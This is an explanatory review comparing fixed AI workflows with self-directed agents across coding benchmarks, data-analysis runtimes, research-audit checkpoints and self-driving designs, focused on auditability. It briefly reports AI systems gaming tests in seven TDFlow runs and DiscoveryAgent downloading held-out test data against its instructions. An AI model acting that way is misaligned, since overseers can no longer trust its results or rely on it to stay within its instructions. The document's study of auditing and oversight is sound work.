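Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent. All seven ran on GPT-4.1 with the same tools and scoring, and with the same limit on steps each time they called the underlying agent. The designs could still make different numbers of calls, so the total budget varied. Averages over three runs on 3,302 questions were:

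| Design | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts, beat the single agent, and almost two-thirds of its net gain came from one of the ten benchmarks. ChatEval, in which agents debate, scored 85% on following detailed instructions, against 63% for the single agent, but only 4% on competition mathematics, against 49%.

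A longer exchange between agents can also lose a right answer. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 grade-school problems in one ChatEval run. The debate turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only six. In such cases, an auditor with the trace could find the right answer, but a user would see only the wrong one.

The large gains reported in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combine the effects of structure, extra computation and tuning, so they don't necessarily contradict the results above. An automated search generated 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of logic puzzle. Accuracy rose from 10% for a single model to 89% on a navigation puzzle, and from 3% to 36% on magic squares. The single model, GPT-5.4, had one attempt at each puzzle, while the workflows could make up to 20 calls to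 smaller versions of it. The search also tested its workflows repeatedly on the same 20 examples of each puzzle at each difficulty.

Comparisons among the workflows are fairer. Those that made independent attempts and then merged them in a single step did somewhat worse than the rest, which suggests that extra attempts alone don't explain the gains. Workflows in which agents took turns adding to a shared document scored 13.5 points higher, by the median across puzzles, than workflows without one. The document also helps auditors, who can read it. But part of the higher score comes from a larger budget, because these workflows cost about twice as much as debates.

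Structure can also save money at a similar score. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) reports three case studies in which compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 points of a single large model's accuracy while cutting response time by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. Part of the savings came from sending only harder inputs to expensive models.

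### Agentless and the free coding agents

Software repair has the longest record of competition between fixed pipelines and agents that choose their own steps. The usual test is SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. A system receives the code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch, which hidden tests check. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of these problems, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that people have confirmed to be solvable.

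Agentless, a 2024 system, replaces the agent's free choice of tools with three fixed phases. It narrows the search from files to functions to exact lines, writes candidate patches, and then tests them to pick one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Agentless beat the agents evaluated alongside it that chose their own steps on SWE-bench Lite, and cost substantially less. The fixed phases also make it simple for an auditor to find where an attempt failed. If the faulty file isn't on the first list, no later phase can correct the omission, and the record shows that the failure happened there.

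Fixed workflows had a large advantage with models that were poor at directing themselves. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) lists DeepSeek V3, a model from late 2024, at 41.0% in the fixed workflow Agentless, compared with 27.8% in OpenHands and 4.2% in SWE-agent, two agents that choose their own steps. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 46.4% in Agentless and 28.6% in SWE-agent.

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) compares several systems running on GPT-4.1, all given the tests that SWE-bench normally hides. Agentless solved 61.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.53 per problem, compared with 49.0% at $0.89 for SWE-agent and 47.8% at $1.32 for OpenHands. The setting was generous to Agentless, which could write up to 40 patches and try each against the real tests. The team's own workflow, also called TDFlow, solved 88.8% at $1.51. It cycles through small agents that propose a patch, debug each failing test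 and try again, and none of them can choose the overall order. The restricted steps and tools left less room for cheating. Engineers read all 800 of the team's runs with human-written tests and found seven in which the system had gamed a test.

*PhoenixRepair* (2026) reran the older comparison on SWE-bench Verified with newer models:

| Model | Agentless | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
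| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 61.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 63.8% | 65.4% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0% | 69.4% | 61.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.6% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.8% |

SWE-agent now leads with all five models, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all five. The change is clearer with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal free agent, which trailed Agentless by up to six points with the first three models and led it by 2.2 with the last two. Agentless still beat three of the seven free agents tested with those two models, so its fixed order has become only a small handicap.

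*PhoenixRepair* attributes the handicap to a fixed pipeline's inability to change strategy in response to how the code runs. Yet its system, which scored highest with all five models (66.0% to 76.0%), also follows a fixed order. It proposes several places to edit, has an agent attempt a repair at each, picks the most promising and tries again. The system chooses its own steps only within each phase. It cost almost twice as much per problem as SWE-agent.

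Other recent systems also mix the two designs. *BLAgent* (2026) replaces Agentless's search for the faulty file with an agent, and the pipeline then fixed up to 102 of 300 bugs instead of 83. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a long agent loop that must work through set phases. Even a single fixed step can help an agent that otherwise chooses its own steps. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *ReCreate* that coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted patch empty, and a compulsory check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

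### The strongest models in simple loops

Nobody appears to have published results for Agentless with the leading models of late 2026. Researchers now usually run those models in agents that choose their own steps, often very simple ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, and *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

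The survey's figures also suggest that elaborate software around the model matters less than it used to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in SWE-agent with extra tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored only two points higher in Google's own setup (76.2%) than in mini-SWE-agent (74.2%).

But this pattern doesn't hold on every benchmark. *Terminal Agents* (2026) tested several free agents with two DeepSeek-V4 models. The choice of agent changed the score by at most 7 points on SWE-bench Lite, but by up to 21 on Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, a newer benchmark. SWE-bench is old and familiar, so results on it may understate how much design still matters.

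Newer tests also show why an auditor might want a separate step for locating the fault. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) tested ten models in three agents that chose their own steps, on 83 tasks that required repairing a bug and identifying the code that caused it. The best model repaired 65.9% of the bugs, but its F1 score for locating the cause, which penalizes both missed and wrongly blamed code, was only 32.3%. A patch can therefore pass its tests even when the agent has identified the cause poorly.

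### What companies deploy

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners about agents in use between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 worked on systems in production or in pilot use. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a structured workflow. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a human stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five.

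One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step but can't skip or reorder them. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a closed test environment, with automated checks before any change reached the real system.

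Pan and colleagues advise against treating these figures as lasting estimates of how common each design is. Most of the interviewed teams worked in the Americas, and survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. Teams that named their models mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. The step counts also don't show whether the person who stepped in read the record before approving the next action.

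### Control, reliability and cost as reasons for structure

The teams said they gave up autonomy to keep the agent controllable and reliable. The study doesn't show how much capability they lost, and most of the teams probably didn't know either. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with known answers, and only 39% of surveyed practitioners had compared their agent with a system that wasn't an agent. The teams therefore chose workflows mostly by judgment. Kumar and colleagues' averages and the early Agentless results suggest that this choice was sensible given the models of 2025.

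Cost seems to matter less in these deployments than in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. Teams said in interviews that even expensive models cost little to run compared with the experts whose time they saved. Saving a dollar per hundred questions matters to a service with millions of requests, but not to a hospital that would otherwise pay a clinician to do the paperwork.

Few teams adopted structured workflows to help external auditors. Asked for their top development priority, 38% of practitioners chose technical performance (which includes reliability), 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Their workflows may still be easy to audit, but only because developers, like auditors, need to find out which step failed.

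The opposing view is that fixed steps are built around the weaknesses of older models. Some evidence supports this. Agentless has lost its lead, and a freer design did better in a side experiment by Fu and colleagues. They ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding-agent software, which created agents and gave them instructions as it went. It answered 66.7% of 165 research questions, compared with 46.7% for the best of their multi-agent designs and 37.6% for their single agent. It also used about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. The software, time limits and conditions all differed, so the result can't be attributed to the freedom alone. But the underlying model was the same, so a stronger model doesn't explain the improvement.

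CaMeL's results suggest the opposite, since the strongest models lost the least capability when they had to commit to a program. In CaMeL the model writes the program, so a better model writes a better program, whereas a handwritten workflow stays the same until somebody revises it.

That may be its largest drawback. Pan and colleagues report that new models can break agents whose prompts and tests depend on the old model's habits, and some teams kept old models running for this reason. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much performance a team can lose by delaying an upgrade. In successive versions of mini-SWE-agent, replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 mini raised the score on SWE-bench by about 17 points, and replacing GLM 4.6 with GLM 5 raised it by about 18, although some other upgrades brought no improvement. A company that postponed an upgrade of that size to protect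 its workflow would lose far more than the two or three points that separate Agentless from SWE-agent.

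## Data-analysis and discovery agents that record every operation

An agent that chooses its own steps has no fixed program for an auditor to read beforehand, but software can still check each step if the agent must state it in a standard form. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a system that does this for data analysis. The model chooses each operation but must submit it with its sources and arguments. The software that carries out the operations, called the runtime, checks each one against the information it already has about the data and can block it before it runs.

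RADAR is meant to reduce silent errors, which are plausible but wrong results from programs that ran without a fault. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an earlier agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans, scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), DS-STAR returned a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure.

### Two rankings merged into 25 rows

One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. An agent without RADAR merged the two tables but didn't specify how their rows matched. In that case, a database pairs each row of the first table with each row of the second, so the result had 25 rows instead of five. The program ran normally and the table looked tidy despite the error.

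RADAR's agent has to use one of eight typed operators, which cover finding files, loading and inspecting tables, running SQL, Python or shell commands, and submitting an answer. For an SQL query, it must give the query itself, the tables the query uses and a name for the result. The mistake then comes to light in three steps:

1. The runtime has already recorded that each ranking has five rows.
2. The agent submits a query that names both rankings as inputs but has no pairing condition.
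3. The runtime looks up the two row counts, rejects the query, and asks for either a pairing condition or an explicit statement that the agent wants every combination.

The agent responded by pairing the entries by rank. The declared inputs let the runtime catch the error by connecting the query to the row counts. The query text alone would not have been enough, because the same merge is harmless when one table has a single row.

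Another check concerns filters. For column $c$ of table $T$, let $L$ be the list of values that the runtime has returned, $d$ the number of distinct values in the column, and $\tau$ the largest number it will list. The list is complete when

$$0 < d \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |L| = |\operatorname{set}(L)| = d,$$

which means that it contains every value exactly once. If a complete list contains only "USA" and "Canada", the runtime rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the two valid names. If the agent has seen only a preview of the column, the runtime lets the filter through, because the value might appear further down. An auditor can use the same record to tell whether a value was absent or the agent just hadn't looked.

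The runtime issues a warning for less certain problems. For example, a query that returns no rows may be correct, so the runtime reports the information it has about the filter values and lets the agent decide. By contrast, *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records runs without requiring the agent to declare anything, which helps to diagnose a failure afterwards but doesn't stop a bad operation.

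### Scores and costs on the same model

Yan and colleagues ran RADAR and six other agents on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the same files and at most 25 decisions by the main agent per task.

| Benchmark | Strongest other agent | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| KramaBench (104 tasks on mixed collections of files) | 0.532 | 0.723 |
| KramaBench, with the right files supplied | 0.580 | 0.747 |
| DA-Code (500 tasks) | 46.4% | 52.9% |
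| DABStep, hard (378 tasks) | 22.8% | 47.1% |
| DABStep, easy (72 tasks) | 86.1% | 80.6% |

The 5.5-point loss on easy tasks amounts to four questions and could be due to chance. RADAR also scored higher on KramaBench with GPT-5.6 Luna (0.738 against 0.610) and with the older GPT-4.1 mini (0.460 against 0.359).

RADAR's model calls for all 104 KramaBench tasks cost $1.16, and each task took 89 seconds on average. The strongest rival, smolagents Deep Research, cost $6.38 and took 636 seconds per task. DA-Agent is a better guide to what an ordinary agent costs, because smolagents Deep Research was unusually expensive. DA-Agent scored 0.467, cost $1.32 and took 105 seconds per task. With the right files supplied, RADAR cost $0.91 and DS-STAR cost $0.93. These costs cover only the calls made while answering, but declaring every operation did not appear to make the agent more expensive to run.

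### What produced the gain

The record made the checks possible, and the agent used feedback from them to correct itself. The scores would have been the same if Yan and colleagues had kept every record secret, so these results don't measure the effect of exposing a record.

RADAR also searches for files differently from its rivals. Before the analysis begins, it profiles each file and notes which parts it has inspected, so that the agent starts with relevant extracts and their locations. Yan and colleagues removed this exploration step and the runtime's checks in turn:

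| | Strongest other agent | RADAR without exploration | RADAR without checks | Full RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 53.2% | 61.6% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| DA-Code | 46.4% | 48.9% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| DABStep | 32.9% | 44.2% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 (DS-STAR) | 409 | 377 | 289 |

The version without checks also lost the feedback and the automatic repair of failed queries, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. That version kept the typed operators and their records, and no other version removed the records, so no ablation separates the effect of declaring operations from the effect of checking them.

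The version without checks still beat the strongest other agent by 4 to 11 points. An agent can therefore declare its operations and score well even when the runtime doesn't check them, but this one might have scored higher if it could have written ordinary code.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) comes closer to testing declaration alone. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions about databases. The model either wrote SQL directly or first filled in a structured contract listing the tables, filters, joins and calculations it intended to use. A validator examined the results afterwards and gave the model no feedback. Accuracy was 20% without the contract and 24% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

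Declaring the steps under the contract didn't make the correct answers much more trustworthy when no software acted on the declaration. Without the contract, 11 of the 20 correct answers came from a computation that failed the validator's checks, for example because it used the wrong filter or join. With the contract, 11 of 24 did. The validator compared each computation with a reference query, so it may have failed some unusual but valid ones.

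Feedback also gives an agent another attempt, and the extra attempt may be what helps. Necula (2026) separated the two effects in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* using 30 questions about Eurostat data, each run three times per condition on Claude Sonnet 5. All conditions below included a description of the dataset.

| Condition | Exactly right | Runnable answers that were wrong |
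|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Up to three attempts, same request sent again | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The error messages produced no measurable improvement, though the uncertainty is about 13 points either way. Much of the gain from retrying came simply from getting past a safety filter, which had rejected 15 of the 90 programs in the one-attempt condition for importing one forbidden module. A second attempt often avoided that rejection.

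RADAR's feedback may still have been useful despite Necula's result. The Eurostat agent received messages only about programs that failed to run or produced badly formatted output, whereas RADAR's runtime can report that a filter value doesn't exist, which is information about the data. To find out whether that information matters, Yan and colleagues would need to test a version of RADAR that rejected the same operations without giving a reason.

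### Errors that pass every check

RADAR made 289 silent errors across the 1,054 tasks, 29% fewer than DS-STAR. It delivered no result in 24 cases, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. Of the results RADAR delivered, 28% were silently wrong. The silent-error count covers only runs that scored zero, so it excludes partly wrong results.

The checks helped most with faulty transformations, such as bad merges, which are the kind of mistake in the ranking example. The share of delivered results containing one fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. Errors in the choice of data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and remained the most common kind. The Harrow Foods pipeline made this kind of error when it failed to fetch the notes to the accounts. A query that divides profit by revenue uses real tables, real columns and a valid calculation, so a runtime would not reject it.

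Checks in other fields have the same weakness. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) tested agents that build computer models of factories. Checking that each model built and ran caught none of the 30 silent errors, while eight checks on the models' behavior flagged 16. In half of the 30 errors, the agent stopped two workstations for an operator's break but left the operator booked as busy. A rule that nobody works at a stopped station can catch this mistake, but the checks didn't catch errors in reading the specification. The researchers also wrote the checks after seeing how the agents failed, so 16 out of 30 is probably optimistic.

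Some apparent silent errors are caused by flaws in the benchmark. In Necula's first version of the experiment, the instructions omitted two formatting rules that the scoring program enforced. The omission lowered the score for the condition with error messages by 23.4 points, even though many of the rejected answers had the right figures.

As with CaMeL's reading model, a record of operations reveals little about how a language model used a long document. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) partly addresses this with software that deletes sentences from the document and reruns the model until removing any one remaining sentence would change the answer. This gives the reader a short extract that reproduces the answer, but other extracts may reproduce it too. In one of the paper's examples, the first sentence alone reproduces the answer, and so do the first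 three together. The software returns all three, because deleting any one of them changes the answer. The extract it returns could therefore have produced the answer, but may not be the text the model originally relied on.

### DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints

Yan and colleagues didn't test whether people could find the remaining errors by reading RADAR's records. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *DiscoveryAgent*, with a system for scientific projects that may last months. In each round, a director agent tests one hypothesis by sending queries to other agents, which write code or search the literature. Between rounds, a scientist can choose the next hypothesis or let the system choose.

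After every query, DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the report so far. It also keeps successive versions of the code, data and figures, labeled by round and query. Few people would read all of this, so a scientist can ask an audit agent, a separate AI model that searches the record, why the system ran an analysis or which file supports a claim. In its read-only form, the audit agent has no tools for editing files or fetching web pages.

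Queen and colleagues didn't compare DiscoveryAgent with a version that saved no checkpoints, so how much saving them reduces its capability is unknown. Comparisons with other agents give little sign of a large loss. In classifying variable stars, DiscoveryAgent scored 86.2%, versus 85.1% for Kosmos, another AI research system, and 84.1% for a coding agent that received repeated prompts to continue. Only its lead over the coding agent was statistically significant. On a protein task without a scientist's guidance, DiscoveryAgent and the best coding agent were almost level, with median correlations of 0.531 and 0.530.

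### Finding claims that contradict the record

To test the audit agents, Queen and colleagues extracted 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on variable stars and altered 25 of them. They inflated numbers, removed caveats or misstated methods, and repeated this with five different selections of claims. GPT-5.6 Sol then had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They scored it by

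$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged claims that were really altered and $R$ is the share of altered claims that it flagged. With the full record, the average score was 0.965. With only the altered report, it was 0.268. An auditor that flagged every claim would score 0.67, so the low score probably means that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged few claims when it had no evidence. The record therefore made a very large difference to this AI auditor.

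The same model did worse with records from Kosmos and the coding agent, although both systems had saved a great deal. One altered claim about Kosmos's data gave the coverage of a color band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file that had the true figure. All three audits of the coding agent's record missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

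The benchmark used one research run per system, and all five selections came from the same 50 claims, so it gives little indication of how much the results would vary between projects. It also tests only whether a report agrees with its record. If the original analysis was wrong but the report described it accurately, an auditor who labeled the claim as supported would still be scored as correct.

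### Eight reviewers and a corrupted paper

For the human study, Queen and colleagues used an earlier DiscoveryAgent run on proteins to produce a research paper, then inserted 36 errors. They had excluded the most obvious candidate errors and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

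| Average per person | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The group with the audit agent found 14 inserted errors, while the four people with only the paper and code found one between them. The 14-fold ratio is very uncertain, because one more find by those four would have halved it. With the audit agent, 42% of reported problems matched an inserted error (14 of 33), compared with 5% without it (1 of 21). Some of the unmatched reports may have identified genuine faults in the paper.

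The study also can't show how much the checkpoints helped, because the group with only the paper and code was not allowed to use AI tools. An ordinary coding assistant might have given that group much of the same benefit. Some of the inserted errors may also have contradicted only the agents' logs, which this group didn't have. A third group with the paper, the code and an AI assistant would show what the checkpoints add.

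Even with the audit agent, reviewers missed about 90% of the inserted errors. The automated auditor had an easier task because it received a numbered list of claims to judge, while the reviewers first had to decide which statements in a paper to question. They also had to watch for the audit agent's own mistakes. In one case, the agent withdrew an error report after a reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

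The audit agents also found serious problems that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data for the protein task, against its instructions. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round, so the team could return to the previous checkpoint, block the source and rerun the later rounds. In a genetics project, an audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. Both problems were visible in the record of what the system had executed. The checkpoints also contain the director agent's stated reasons for each query, but these are only the agent's own reports.

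### Readers who see the steps behind a number

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that analyzes website visits and attaches its recorded steps to each number it reports. If the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their carts, a reader can see that it selected mobile users in South Africa, found that 67.3% had added an item to their cart and 36% had reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

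In their second experiment, 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten claims, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). Each person saw one of three versions:

| What people saw | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Claims and the program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Claims and recorded steps, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

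People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. Those who saw the code could partly tell them apart without any markings or AI help, even though most had little or no programming experience. This is the best evidence here that an exposed record helps people by itself, although it covers only their ratings, not what they would have done with the claims.

The much larger effect of the recorded steps depends on the red markings. Law and colleagues had planted the errors, so they could mark every one correctly, but a real checker would miss some. In their first experiment, where every claim was correct, unmarked steps raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. They didn't test wrong claims with unmarked steps, so a neat list of steps might also make people more confident in an error the checker missed.

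## Self-driving cars

A self-driving car can also produce a tidy record, such as a list of the vehicles, people and lanes it has detected. The list explains the car's behavior only if the software that chooses its path uses the list.

### Object lists and learned features

Self-driving cars traditionally use a modular stack. A perception module turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with lasers) into a list of objects and their positions. A prediction module forecasts how those objects will move, a planning module picks a path, and a controller steers and brakes to follow it. Stanley, which won a US government race for driverless vehicles in 2005, ran about thirty modules (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, 2020). After a crash, investigators can check whether the perception module missed a pedestrian or the planning module picked a bad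 path.

Fixed interfaces also let engineers test or replace one module without checking the whole system again. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) warns that this becomes harder as modules start to depend on each other. If the car's plan and its forecast for a cyclist each depend on the other, the car can behave badly even when every module passes on permissible values.

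A pure end-to-end network replaces the whole stack. It takes in sensor data and puts out a path or steering commands, and it learns for itself which patterns matter. Tampuu and colleagues give an example of what this can gain. At night, a car hidden from view may betray itself by the glow of its headlights on other objects. An end-to-end network can learn to slow down for the glow, but a planner that receives only a list of visible objects can't, because the hidden car isn't on the list. If $x$ is the sensor data, $D$ the perception module and $P$ the planner, the modular car's action is $a = P(D(x))$. At the same speed and on the same route, two scenes with the same list must therefore lead to the same action:

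$$D(x_1) = D(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; a_1 = a_2.$$

Engineers could add headlight glow to the list, but they would have to think of every such clue beforehand and decide what each one means. A ball rolling into a residential street is a reason to brake, since a child may follow it, but on a highway, braking hard may be more dangerous than hitting the ball.

Many systems that researchers call end-to-end are hybrids. UniAD, a 2023 research model that many later papers use for comparison, has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes how these parts exchange dense features, which are large arrays of learned numbers, instead of object lists. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that such systems count as end-to-end despite their separate parts, because training couples all the parts to the final driving behavior.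 General Motors calls its own hybrid "Compound AI". *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) explains that the hybrid's planner receives both readable objects and embeddings, which are learned vectors like those in latent reasoning.

| Design | What the planner receives | What an outsider could read |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Objects, lanes and forecasts | The planner's actual inputs |
| Pure end-to-end | Nothing separate, since one network does everything | Sensor data and the chosen path |
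| Hybrid | Embeddings, often with objects as well | Objects that the planner may or may not use |

### Waymo's design

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a hybrid in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025. Its software has three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces objects, descriptions of them, and embeddings.
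- A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, it can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.
- A world decoder takes in the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates paths for the car.

During training, error signals flow back through the whole network, so the first two parts learn to produce information useful to the decoder. The network also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements, which Waymo uses to check paths while the car is driving, run large simulations efficiently, and score the car's behavior for further training.

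A separate validation layer checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo's August 2026 post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, describes how the layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Like CaMeL's interpreter, the layer enforces rules from outside the model that proposes the actions. But Waymo's layer is partly AI, so an auditor couldn't simply read it like a rulebook. Neither Waymo post reports how often the layer rejects a path.

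### The argument over a single network

Tesla once used a modular design because it was easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said the company abandoned it because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He also considers the interface between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined, in remarks quoted in the blog post *Introduction*.

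Wayve, a British company, trains one network for the whole driving task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies expect simple designs to outperform complex ones as data and computing power grow, as has often happened elsewhere in AI. The headlight example supports this expectation, because giving the planner more data can't recover information that the design has discarded.

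Waymo's strongest argument is that a company has to show its cars are safe before it removes the driver, and engineers who know which objects are in a scene can test whether the encoder finds them. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, told Understanding AI that a monolithic design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Large language models can also respond too slowly when someone steps out from behind a parked car, and they judge distances poorly.

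Waymo says it has tried purely end-to-end designs. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that they fell short of the company's safety standard for a service as large as its own. He gave no test results, and Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry would also favor Waymo, which has by far the longest record of driverless operation.

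Waymo's and Wayve's designs may be more similar than the companies suggest. Waymo trains its modules jointly, and Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" that the company has said little about. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether to put some of the information into a form that people and checking software can read.

### EMMA

Waymo's researchers have also built a nearly pure end-to-end model, *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from a small version of Gemini. The model receives camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as text. It writes its planned path as a list of coordinates. With other prompts, it can list objects or lanes, but it doesn't need to do so before planning.

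Hwang and colleagues compared EMMA with improved versions of two earlier Waymo models, MotionLM and Wayformer. The earlier models received object lists, traffic-light states and road maps, which Waymo had prepared with lidar and human labels. Each model's score is the distance between its predicted path and the path the human driver took, measured five seconds ahead.

| Model | Distance from the human's path |
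|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.696 m |
| Wayformer | 0.628 m |
| EMMA, same training data | 0.681 m |
| EMMA with Waymo's internal data | 0.610 m |
| EMMA with internal data and written reasons | 0.543 m |

When trained on the same driving data, EMMA beat MotionLM but not Wayformer. It overtook Wayformer only after training on 203,000 hours of Waymo's own driving, about 355 times as much as the public dataset contains. This supports the case for a single network, since EMMA can learn from recorded driving without anyone labeling objects. But the older models apparently weren't trained on the extra data, so the results don't show which design would benefit more from it.

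The written reasons also seem to make EMMA auditable without reducing its capability. Before giving a path, EMMA can output a description of the scene, the coordinates and behavior of important objects, and a decision such as keeping its low speed. In a separate comparison, these reasons improved planning by 6.7%. Including the decision helped most, while the scene description made no difference.

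Yet Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality when the model wrote its path first and its reasons afterwards. Reasons written after the path can't have influenced it, so the benefit probably comes from training the model to produce reasons, which could improve the network's internal features even if the path never depends on the text.

Hwang and colleagues list three obstacles to using EMMA on the road. It can't use lidar or radar, it needs more computing power than conventional models, and testing it realistically requires expensive simulation of camera images.

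### Replayed driving

EMMA's scores come from replay, also called open-loop testing. The model proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the score measures how far that path is from the human driver's. The recorded car follows the human's path whatever the model proposes, so the model's errors never affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the model directs, and a small drift can put the car somewhere the model's training never covered.

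A model can do well in replay without any view of the road. On nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives, EMMA's average error was 0.32 meters and UniAD's was 0.66. A small network that relies on the car's own motion had an error of 0.35 meters. Most drivers keep moving in much the same way for the next three seconds, so a model that assumes they will can score well.

Replay can penalize safety checks. *SparseDrive* (2024) reports that correcting a planned path to avoid detected objects, as UniAD does, seriously increased replay error. Replay can also overstate the benefit of more training data. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that replay scores kept improving as data grew, while closed-loop driving stopped improving. EMMA's gains from more data had not leveled off, but Hwang and colleagues also measured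 those gains in replay.

### Textbook planners in a learned car

The most direct closed-loop comparison changes only the planner. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) froze UniAD's perception and tried sixteen handwritten planners in place of its learned one. These planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and maps of the drivable area, along with the car's own motion and a route instruction. They had no access to UniAD's dense features, so all their information about the surroundings came from outputs a person could inspect.

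The best planner searches for a drivable route around fixed obstacles, then calculates the steering and speed, checking each moment against the forecast positions of other cars. Look tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real drives as realistic camera images and adds other cars. The score, from 0 to 100, combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. Results on the same 436 scenarios were:

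| System | Score |
|---|---|
| WA-JEPA (learned, 2026) | 44.9 |
| UniAD's perception with the best textbook planner | 41.8 |
| DrivoR (learned) | 35.3 |
| UniAD with its own planner | 32.0 |
| LTF (learned) | 26.3 |
| VAD (learned) | 16.1 |

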